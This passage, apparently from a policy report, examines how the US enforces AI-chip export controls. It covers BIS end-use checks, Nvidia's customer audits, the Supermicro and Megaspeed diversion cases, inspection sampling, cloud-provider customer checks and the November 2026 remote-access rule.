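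BIS then tells the Malaysian government, the company or both that it wants to visit, and an officer arranges a date through the US embassy. US officials have no power to enter a foreign warehouse by force, so they need the host government's consent and the buyer's cooperation. The advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. Some governments have stalled. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the unchecked company to its public Unverified List. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List.

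At the site, the officer asks to see the servers, finds out what they are used for and collects evidence for a report, which recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means that the company is using the goods as the export rules allow. "Unfavourable" means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as servers that had gone to another user. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access, had disappeared from its address or could not show what had happened to the goods. The specialist records the result, and a supervisor decides the final rating.

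A favourable rating ends the matter. After an unfavourable one, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list, which BIS uses to screen future licence applications, and opens a lead for investigators. A company that BIS could not verify also goes on the watch list, and the specialist nominates it for the Unverified List. Sellers can still export to companies on that list, but they can no longer use the exceptions that let some controlled goods travel without a licence. For goods that need no licence, they must first get a signed statement from the buyer about how it will use them. This penalty is fairly mild, which makes sense because an unverified rating is not a finding of diversion, but it means a buyer gains little by refusing a check.

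In the 2022 and 2023 US fiscal years, BIS made 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus. It rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable because officers found signs of a violation, and 94 unverified because officers did not complete the check.

### Eleven officers abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the checks.

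There were 11 of these officers as of 2025, many of them covering several countries, according to a House bill on congress.wiki (2025). That comes to nearly 150 checks per officer per year, or about three a week, including travel. The bill would post at least 20 officers abroad under a five-year programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also sought more money. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the agency estimated its defence-related spending at $239 million, about twice the 2024 amount, and promised a significant increase in enforcement overseas. Its annual report described a "major ramp-up" of enforcement staff in 2026, so the number of officers abroad may have grown since the bill's count.

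The small number of checks before shipment matters a great deal for chips. Until November 2026, sellers generally didn't need a licence to send AI servers to companies in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so BIS had no application to prompt an early check. A rule it issued that month requires licences for those countries, and for Indonesia and Brazil. MeriTalk notes an exception for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if they meet reporting requirements. BIS can now check many other buyers before the chips leave, if it has enough staff.

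Checks inside China are rarer still. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong over five years, against 9.3 million exports. The auditors correctly describe this as less than 1 percent, but the share is far smaller, about 0.007 percent, or one export in 14,600. The export total appears to include goods of every kind, so the share is not a fair measure of how often BIS checks the most sensitive ones.

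The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks BIS had approved were still open after months or years. Nobody had made the visit in 23 of these cases. Most of the other 76 checks had taken place, but specialists had not rated them or sent them to a supervisor, and half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. Specialists had also not put the Chinese companies on the watch list after 13 checks with unsatisfactory results. BIS managers learned of these problems from the auditors. The agency's case system can't send reminders, so somebody has to open each record to see whether it is overdue.

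BIS disputed the auditors' conclusion that it had not taken adequate action, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. But it accepted both of their recommendations, to monitor each check until it closes and to report regularly to the head of enforcement.

The earlier audit also found problems with selection. One specialist searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know or use the agency's targeting guidelines, and none had formally assessed the risks in their region. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets. They could easily have missed a buyer of AI servers, even one whose purchases would have looked odd to anyone who examined them.

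### Visits by the sellers

A seller can include the right to visit a customer in the sales contract, so it doesn't need a treaty or an embassy. It can refuse to ship more chips to a customer who doesn't allow a visit. It also has the sales records and knows what the machines should look like.

On 13 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had cut the number of Asian customers authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half. Reuters summarised the story but could not immediately confirm it (Nair, *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*). Three people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that over the previous few months Nvidia had tightened its scrutiny in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan and drawn up a "white list" of companies that passed. Its staff visited data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users. *Nvidia slashes list of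 authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) adds that the company telephoned customers to check whether their businesses were genuine.

More than half of the previous customers, particularly neoclouds, failed Nvidia's first review, though they could make changes and reapply. The Commerce Department provided oversight and political backing, according to the report. Failing the review does not mean that a company diverted chips, and without Nvidia's criteria it is hard to tell whether the old checks were lax or the new ones are very strict. The result does suggest that many companies had been buying chips without evidence that would satisfy Nvidia on closer review.

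When buyers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, dropping a customer costs it little, because it can sell the same chips to somebody else. Remaining as strict when chips are plentiful would be better evidence that Nvidia is willing to lose sales.

*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), published in November on the technology site TechRadar, describes a further condition, a reported demand that foreign cloud companies earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Checking this requires the cloud company's accounts and some way of knowing who really owns the companies that pay it, which a visitor to a data centre can't learn by looking at the machines.

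### What the visitors saw in the Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Supermicro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the charges without naming the manufacturer, but BIS and Supermicro have both confirmed that it is Supermicro. A South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025, ostensibly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that the defendants helped send servers on to China and had thousands of non-working replicas placed in warehouses to show visitors. The defendants are presumed innocent.

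Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later inspected the buyer's purchases. The Justice Department doesn't describe either procedure step by step, but the alleged preparations make sense only if the visitors were going to count and examine the machines and compare the serial numbers on the labels with the sales records.

All of those tests can succeed without a single working server in the building. Counting the objects and looking at their casings shows only how many there are and that they have the right shape. A serial number on a label should match the sales record, because the manufacturer did sell a machine with that number, but the label may no longer be on that machine. Storing the servers in a warehouse also removed most of the evidence that a working data centre would have provided, such as power use, heat and computing jobs. If a visitor had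 picked one box and tried to switch on the server inside, a replica could not have responded.

It is less clear whom the replicas deceived. The Justice Department describes an "attempt" to pass the Commerce inspection but does not say that it worked. Gerut (2026) writes in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* that the replicas were meant to fool both audits. Surveillance cameras filmed the preparations, and prosecutors published the pictures.

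Senior people on Supermicro's sales side also allegedly deceived the colleagues who checked the sales, a problem that better technical tests would not have solved. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company, and another ran its Taiwan office. They allegedly helped to prepare false documents naming the buyer as the end user, so the compliance team's paperwork matched what its auditors later saw in the warehouse. That match was much weaker evidence if the same people had produced the documents and staged the warehouse.

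Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said that the alleged conduct broke its policies, that it had a robust compliance programme and that it was cooperating with the government. Its financial auditor, Ernst & Young, had resigned in October 2024, saying it could no longer rely on what management told it. A special committee of Supermicro's board found no evidence of fraud and disputed the firm's reasons for leaving. The resignation gives outsiders a reason to want more than the company's own assurance about its export checks, though it does not show that those checks were deficient.

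Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes a similar allegation in another case. Prosecutors charged Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia technology company, who allegedly helped organise sham inspections to mislead US authorities about where Nvidia chips had gone. The chips were already under official scrutiny, so the problem extends beyond audits by sellers.

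### Comparing servers with electricity

Critics say a site visit was not needed to spot a problem with the Supermicro buyer. Prosecutors call the buyer only "Company-1", but Bloomberg identified it as OBON, a company in Bangkok. According to Engadget's account of the Bloomberg report, officials said Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the data-centre space, about 100 megawatts, to run the servers it was buying. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

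A rough calculation shows where such a figure could come from. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, then $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 of them. At ten kilowatts each, they draw 83 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment bring the total to around 100. Prices vary and newer servers use more power, so the total could be off by a third or more in either direction, but it would still be far too large for a company with no data centre to explain.

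Nvidia rejected the criticism. A spokesperson said that when a young company in a friendly country plans to expand, this is good for the United States and no cause for suspicion, and added that a startup can borrow against its servers to pay for other things, including data-centre space.

Data centres take years to build and chips are scarce, so a company may sensibly buy servers before it has somewhere to run them. Jensen Huang told the Senate that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months. If a buyer lacks the electricity to run its servers, that is therefore a reason to ask questions, but not proof of diversion. A buyer with a real plan can easily answer by showing a lease, a contract with a power company and a date on which the machines will start. The seller can confirm these with the landlord and the power company, and can hold back the next shipment until the first one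 is running. A startup loses money every month that $2.5 billion of servers sits in boxes, so it should want them running at least as soon as the seller does.

This test is also harder to cheat than a warehouse visit. A smuggler can stage a display of servers for one afternoon, but power bills come from another company every month. The test can still miss some diversion, because a buyer with a large data centre could run some of its servers there and divert the rest, and the totals would look plausible.

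### Megaspeed, from 2024 to 2026

Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres. The company began in Singapore as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

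The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. Jensen Huang testified that he learned of a federal investigation "sometime in 2024". In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

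In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean police made an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The interview showed that she was still in charge, which a search of company records would not have shown. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* reports that she had stopped being a director in November 2023. Nvidia also put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

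The suspicions became public in October 2025. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* relays a New York Times report that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly either re-exported them to China or let Chinese companies use them. An end-use check can address only the first allegation, because servers don't move when they are used remotely.

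The two departments published their account on 16 November 2026. It contained no charges, and Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the departments did not explain why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. The six are Megaspeed's parent, three Malaysian subsidiaries, a Thai subsidiary, and a Singapore company that is owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with one of the subsidiaries. The listing is an official judgement that the companies acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, and it requires much less proof than a criminal conviction.

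On 3 December, Jensen Huang told the Senate under oath that Nvidia had sent people to Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and that they had found nothing to substantiate the claims of diversion, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted*. But Megaspeed also had machines it had not yet installed, and "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes," The Korea Times quotes Huang as saying. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the no-sell list when he heard of this, and Huang said he himself found out later. Huang said Nvidia still had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, but that it was investigating.

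Both parts of this account can be true, because the visitors may have seen thousands of servers running in Malaysia, as Megaspeed had declared, without learning anything about the ones in the boxes. "No evidence of diversion" would then be misleading about the whole purchase, even though it accurately described the machines they examined. This would also explain why Nvidia's staff could account for only part of what Megaspeed had imported.

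*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes Senator Elizabeth Warren's opening statement, in which she accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted all of Megaspeed's chips. She cited reports that some had turned up in Shanghai. Gigabyte traced a rack there to a Malaysian customer but has not named the customer, so its statement doesn't confirm a link to Megaspeed.

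Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement on 12 November 2026, it said that it took its duties under US export law extremely seriously, had cooperated with BIS inspections, and had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. Investigations continued in Singapore and the United States.

### Seventeen months between two lists

Megaspeed was on Nvidia's private list for 17 months before the government added it to its own. A private list binds only the company that keeps it, and perhaps partners that agree to follow it, so other suppliers could sell to Megaspeed until 23 November 2026 wherever the general rules allowed.

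The private list may not have worked even for Nvidia's own chips. Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, and asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered two of Megaspeed's subsidiaries. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a partisan but detailed account, notes that the Commerce Department had answered neither point. Huang told senators that Nvidia was learning "in real time" which companies were affiliated with Megaspeed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful*. If Nvidia did not know all the affiliates in December 2026, it is unlikely to have named them all on a list 18 months earlier.

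The US government has not officially explained its delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months but that the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. He also criticised the seller, telling CNBC that the real question was "Did Nvidia know their client", according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Two people familiar with the case told reporters that Singapore's authorities had received only limited help from Washington when they tried to trace server shipments.

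An on-site check is of limited use if nobody acts on the result. Nvidia apparently considered the unopened boxes serious enough to stop selling to a customer worth billions of dollars. BIS treats restricted access as grounds for an unverified rating, so Megaspeed could have been put on the Unverified List in 2025 if it had refused a BIS officer in a similar way. The departments have not disclosed how BIS rated its own check, or whether Nvidia told the agents about the boxes.

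### How many machines to check

No inspector can examine every server that a large buyer owns, so inspectors usually check a sample. The chance of catching a cheat then depends on the share of items that are false (*f*), the number of items the inspector checks (*n*), and the chance that one check exposes a false item (*s*). An item is false if the machine is missing or a replica has replaced it.

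An item chosen at random is false with probability *f*, and the check then exposes it with probability *s*. A single check therefore finds a problem with probability *s* × *f* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *s* × *f*. The chance that all *n* checks find nothing is this last number multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − *s* × *f*)^*n*

In the registry example, with 5 percent of the chips missing and 60 perfect checks, the chance of detection was about 95 percent. If checks expose only one in ten of the false items they examine, that chance falls to 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26 percent. The false share is 5 percent throughout the table.

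| Items checked | Perfect check (*s* = 1) | Even chance (*s* = 0.5) | Weak check (*s* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 200 | over 99% | 99% | 63% |
| 600 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

An inspector using the weak check must inspect about 600 items to do as well as with a perfect check on 60. Improving the check is usually cheaper than inspecting more items.

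The formula assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is doubtful for replicas. If somebody has made a thousand identical ones, an inspector who can't recognise the first will probably not recognise the sixtieth. If *s* = 0.1 means a one-in-ten chance that the inspector's method works on this kind of replica at all, the chance of detection can never exceed 10 percent, however many boxes the inspector opens. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case describe a warehouse where nearly everything was fake, so one check that could tell a working server from a replica would probably have been enough, while reading a thousand labels might have found nothing.

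The formula also assumes that the inspector chooses the items at random from a complete list. If the host chooses, *f* is effectively zero, because a dishonest host will show only real machines. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia's staff could not account for about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, or 37 percent. If an inspector had picked ten chips at random from the import records and asked to see them, the chance of picking at least one of the unaccounted chips would have been 99 percent. Some of those chips may have been legitimately stored in boxes, so an inspector should be entitled to have any box opened and should record a refusal as a failed check.

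### What to inspect, and who should do it

Inspections work best on a running machine that the inspector has picked from the seller's records. Software can then read the identifiers inside the chips, and recent chips can also prove their identity with a signed reply. If servers are still in boxes, the inspector can have a few switched on at a test bench. If that is impossible, the accurate result is "not yet verified", with a date for another visit once the buyer has installed them. A second visit is worthwhile even after a good first one, because a server can be moved from Malaysia to China within a month.

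If it takes half an hour to unpack a server, start it and read its identifiers, checking 60 servers takes 30 hours, or about four working days. An officer who makes nearly 150 visits a year would need almost 600 days to do this at every visit. BIS would have to reserve such checks for the largest buyers of AI chips and decide where to go first using the comparison of servers with electricity, which takes an hour at a desk.

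The seller's staff could do much of this work well, because they have the sales records and the software, and the buyer wants to stay on good terms with them. But they also work for a company that earns money if the buyer passes. Even without lying, a visitor can weaken a check by accepting the host's choice of building, leaving some boxes closed to protect the relationship, or reporting the machines they saw without mentioning the ones they didn't. The temptation is stronger when the customer is more valuable, and Megaspeed was the most valuable customer in the region.

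It also helps to know who is responsible for export compliance. Lawmakers said after the closed interviews that Huang had portrayed Teter as in charge of it, while Teter told them he was not. Nvidia has since formed an export control committee. Huang's own position was also compromised. He testified that he had a personal relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 until early 2026, a period that includes the no-sell decision, and that he did not report it to Nvidia's board or the government. By his account, Teter made the decision without him. But a board that did not know of the relationship could not keep him away from the matter, and outsiders now have to rely on his account.

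Government inspectors may not be independent, even though they don't earn money on chip sales. BIS leaves some end-use checks on firearms to staff of the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that without guidance BIS could not be confident that these staff were qualified and impartial. Political pressure is another risk. RedState, citing the New York Times, reports that the Justice Department asked the Commerce agents on the Megaspeed case to pause their work, and that Teter had contacted them in August 2025 after they declined to meet Nvidia. The Commerce Department maintains that its agents followed procedure, and Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the case.

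A sensible arrangement would be for the seller to supply the list of machines and the tools to identify them, and for someone it does not employ to pick the sample and carry out the check. The inspector would send the full result, including every refusal, to BIS and the seller at the same time, so that neither could quietly set it aside. Megaspeed's planned inventory could be a first trial of this arrangement. The law firm is working for Megaspeed, so its count will persuade outsiders only if it starts from the sellers' records of what Megaspeed and its affiliates received. Counting only the chips that Megaspeed chooses to show would not resolve the question of the boxes, which Nvidia's visitors also left open.

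## What cloud providers know about their customers

An inspector may find every server in Johor at its declared location without learning who is using the servers. The cloud provider knows at least part of the answer because it has to bill its customers.

### What a provider sees without opening a customer's files

A cloud provider renting 10,000 H100s to a customer for 90 days needs a contract and a way to collect payment before the rental starts, so it has a company name, an address, a signature and bank account details. For a rental this large, its sales staff will usually also have asked what the chips are for. A customer who rents one server for an afternoon may have given only an email address and a card number. A know-your-customer (KYC) check should go further and establish who owns the customer and what it intends to do.

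While a customer rents chips, the provider logs their type, number and location and the hours they run, because the bill depends on these. It also measures power use to manage cooling, and network traffic to find faults. Power and traffic give a rough idea of what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results continually and draw fairly steady power for weeks, while little data leaves the building. When the same chips serve a finished model to the public, small messages enter and leave the building all day, and the load is highest when users are awake.

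In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude that providers could probably distinguish large-scale training from the running of finished models, and estimate how much computation each customer used. Providers already collect most of the data they would need to do this. But the researchers list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. A customer could disguise a training run with artificial traffic or an uneven load, although this would waste some computing time.

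These records don't show what data went into a model or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. To learn that today, a provider would need access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", hardware that keeps data hidden even from the provider while the chips work on it, will eventually help by letting a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest. But ordinary records can already support a serious inquiry. When Microsoft reviewed an Israeli military customer in 2025, it relied on its own business records and didn't open the customer's files.

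### Estimating a training run from a bill

The bill for 10,000 chips over 90 days shows 21.6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would be about $43 million. Anyone who has the bill can estimate the most computation that could have gone into a model:

training computation = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and 40 percent is a reasonable guess for a well-run job. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, and an H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so:

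10,000 × 989 trillion × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks. This customer would pass the threshold after about 29 days and reach three times that amount by the end of the rental.

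| Assumption changed | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Utilisation of 20 percent | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit operations throughout, at the same utilisation | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Only a third of the hours spent on the final model | 1.0 × 10^25 |

The provider can partly check utilisation, because idle chips draw less power. This customer would stay under the European threshold only if utilisation fell below 13 percent, which would be a very wasteful use of $43 million. Bit length is harder for the provider to check, but it matters less here because 8-bit work would only raise the estimate.

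The larger uncertainty is how the customer divided the hours. Developers run many experiments before the main run and sometimes abandon a run halfway. They may also train several models on one rental, or use some of the chips to serve a model they already have. If the customer trained three equal models one after another, each would have used about 10^25 operations, right at the threshold. The estimate can also be too low, because the European threshold counts all the computation used to train a model, and the customer may have done the first half of the training elsewhere. The bill is therefore good evidence that the customer could have trained a model above the threshold, and a reason to ask the customer whether it did.

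### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers should have legal duties because they stand between AI developers and governments. Governments already use other private companies this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks keep records and act against money laundering.

In the first proposed role, *securer*, the provider protects models and data from theft and keeps attackers from shutting down services that many people depend on. As a *record keeper*, it stores high-level information about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident to a real person or company. As a *verifier*, it actively checks customers' identities and some claims about their work, such as whether a training run was reported when it should have been. As an *enforcer*, it refuses or withdraws service when a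 customer breaks the rules.

Customers want the first of these anyway. The other three require the provider to work for the government as well as for its customers, and enforcement is the hardest to get right. A cloud provider knows how much computation a customer uses but seldom what it is for, whereas a bank that blocks a payment usually knows the sum and the recipient. The provider often couldn't judge whether the work is harmful, so it would have to act on a legal fact, such as a missing licence. A mistaken cut-off could also stop a hospital's software or ruin weeks of a customer's training run.

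The bank comparison also assumes that the intermediary and the customer are different companies. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and other leading developers have close ties to their providers. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies itself, since a developer could otherwise escape them by calling its use internal. This is sensible, but the developer would then be reporting on itself. Where the largest training runs take place on a developer's own chips, someone independent would still have to check the developer's records against the machines.

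### Splitting, resale and confidentiality

A customer can stay below any reporting threshold by renting from several providers, each of which sees only its own share. Splitting one training run across providers is awkward because the chips have to exchange so much data, but some kinds of work divide easily. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports the views of an expert working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Several members thought that if a customer could divide a sensitive job among about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower than the size of job that concerns officials.

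Lowering the threshold would bring many more people under scrutiny. A tenth of the threshold BIS chose in November 2026 would be about 76 H100s, or ten servers, which a university department or a small startup could rent. To notice that ten small rentals belong together, providers would also have to compare payment details, login times and the software that coordinates the work, possibly across competing companies. Tang and Tran point out that most affected users would be lawful. Other members of the group replied that a well-chosen threshold could stay narrow, since frontier training uses orders of magnitude more computing power than ordinary research.

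Resellers can keep a provider from knowing who uses its chips. If a provider rents 2,000 chips to a broker that rents them on to five companies, the provider's records may list only the broker as a customer, and the documents it collected for its KYC check don't identify the five companies. Tang and Tran cite reports that actors linked to China reached cloud services by hiding behind intermediaries in countries with lax rules. The remedy is to require the broker to make the same checks and hand over the results, but a broker whose main asset is its customer list will resist this.

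Honest customers have reasons to object too. A competitor can infer from the size and timing of a rental that a developer is training a large model and roughly when it will be ready, and several big providers compete with the developers they serve. Foreign governments may not want US companies to keep records on their laboratories and ministries for the US government. Heim and colleagues accept that strict rules in one country could push customers to providers elsewhere, and they consider broad international adoption necessary for their scheme. Tang and Tran add that each new layer of monitoring gives a country another reason to build its own computing capacity, out of US sight.

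### From hackers to AI training

The US government first wanted to identify cloud customers because foreign hackers were renting servers from American companies, attacking from them, and abandoning them before investigators could find out who had rented them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

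The department published its proposal three years later, in January 2024. It would have required each provider to run a customer identification programme that recorded names, addresses, means of payment and the ultimate owners of accounts. It also included a requirement from President Biden's executive order of October 2023 that providers tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. These requirements did not cover American customers, a gap that Heim and colleagues wanted to close for anyone using computing power on a frontier scale.

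Biden's order also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The customer with 10,000 H100s would have needed about 290 days to reach that threshold. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for that requirement. Trump's 2021 order remained in force, but the Commerce Department had not finalized the customer identification proposal by the time Biden left office.

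Export controls developed separately and left it unclear whether they covered rentals. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised cloud companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In 2023 the agency barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, without saying whether that included an entity that only rented them. National Law Review reports that Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them abroad, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers.

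Officials were worried about remote access to chips well before they acted. In July 2025, Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* relayed a Bloomberg report of a draft rule for those two countries and mentioned this concern. In January 2026, when BIS opened a path for H200 sales to China, it required buyers to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to guard against unauthorised remote users, according to the Federal Register (2026). On 31 May, the agency confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to receive advanced chips, Mondaq (2026) reports. None of these steps made clear whether an ordinary cloud company in Malaysia could rent chips to a Chinese customer.

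### The November 2026 rule, clause by clause

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses what cloud providers know about customers who make large rentals. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company has data centres in Johor and Kuala Lumpur. At each one it rents 400 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese software company, which uses them to train a chatbot. The cloud company wants to buy more servers.

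The server maker needs a licence if it knows the servers are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for companies from the restricted countries. These are Macau and about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An H100 provides 15,824 TPP, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. TechCrunch put it at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For the newer B200s, it is about 330 chips, or fewer than five racks of 72.

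The threshold is based on computing capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses it. At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than the leading AI developers. The customer with 10,000 H100s would be at 13 times the threshold.

Each of the Malaysian company's sites provides about 6.3 million TPP to the Singapore subsidiary, well below the threshold. But BIS counts *linked data centres* together, meaning sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single system. If the network between Johor and Kuala Lumpur works like that, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the rule applies. If the sites operate separately, the rule may not apply. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the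 rest.

It is less clear whose rentals to add together. Most law firms describe a total provided to "companies" from the restricted countries, which suggests adding up all such customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to a single company and suggests tracking capacity for each customer group. Ten unrelated Chinese startups renting 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold on the first reading, but none would come near it on the second. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up rentals among the points companies should consider raising in comments to BIS.

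The test is where the customer's *ultimate parent company* has its headquarters, so a Singapore address doesn't exempt the customer. Because of the words "to or for", a customer whose parent is also in Singapore can trigger the rule by training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one, as Holland & Knight explain from the rule's preamble. The cloud company's own records would rarely show this, so it would have to ask the customer about its business and who owns the companies it serves.

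The rule requires the server maker to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, including whether people or companies from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. The server maker must be able to show this information to BIS. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, that is a *red flag*, and the server maker is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it resolves the matter before shipping.

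This presumption may turn out to be the most useful part of the rule, because a seller that ships without asking now takes a legal risk, when previously it was safer not to ask. But the presumption applies to a refusal to answer, so a front company can avoid it by lying. The seller still has to check the answers against company registers and the data centre's electricity use, or against the owner named in loan documents. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask for the information they need.

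Even if the Malaysian company's answer raised no concerns at the time of sale, it will need permission if it starts a large rental to a Chinese customer two years later. BIS will treat the rental as a new transfer of the chips, even though they haven't moved. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn their customers of this in writing. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of US parts doesn't cover a server built abroad around a US chip if the person relying on it knows of the forbidden use.

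Data centres have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence for services that began before the rule. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so a provider that already has all the chips it wants may feel less pressure than one that is still growing. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that this clause covers a "significant volume" of computing power but does not define the term, though the 12 million threshold is the natural guess.

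The *recommender-system exclusion* covers computing power used only to rank, filter or suggest products and content, as a shopping site or a video app does. The seller must file a report that identifies the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the seller made. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify, so the Chinese company's chatbot would not. The exclusion matters a great deal to companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which need recommender systems and also develop generative models. A provider that sees only which chips a customer uses and for how long could find it hard to tell the two kinds of work apart, so the filing will depend heavily on what the customer says. The exclusion may not last. Katten found that the rule's preamble conflicts with its text by giving operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before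 they need a licence.

Separately, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will rent them. It decides case by case, considering how well each country enforces export controls. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from this part of the rule only, so an American provider in Johor that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company can still trigger the data-centre clause.

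In return for the exemption, the exporter must file monthly reports, due on the first business day of the following month. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further end users, the product and its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. National Law Review's summary lists no field for rentals. BIS will therefore learn each month how many chips American companies are sending to the five countries, but not who logs in to them.

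BIS will learn about rentals mainly through licence applications, the filings on recommender systems and any records it asks to see. That is more than it had before, and the applications due by February could give it a first list of the largest Chinese rentals abroad. It still won't know the total, because smaller rentals need no licence and providers don't have to report them.

### Halted shipments and an unclear procedure

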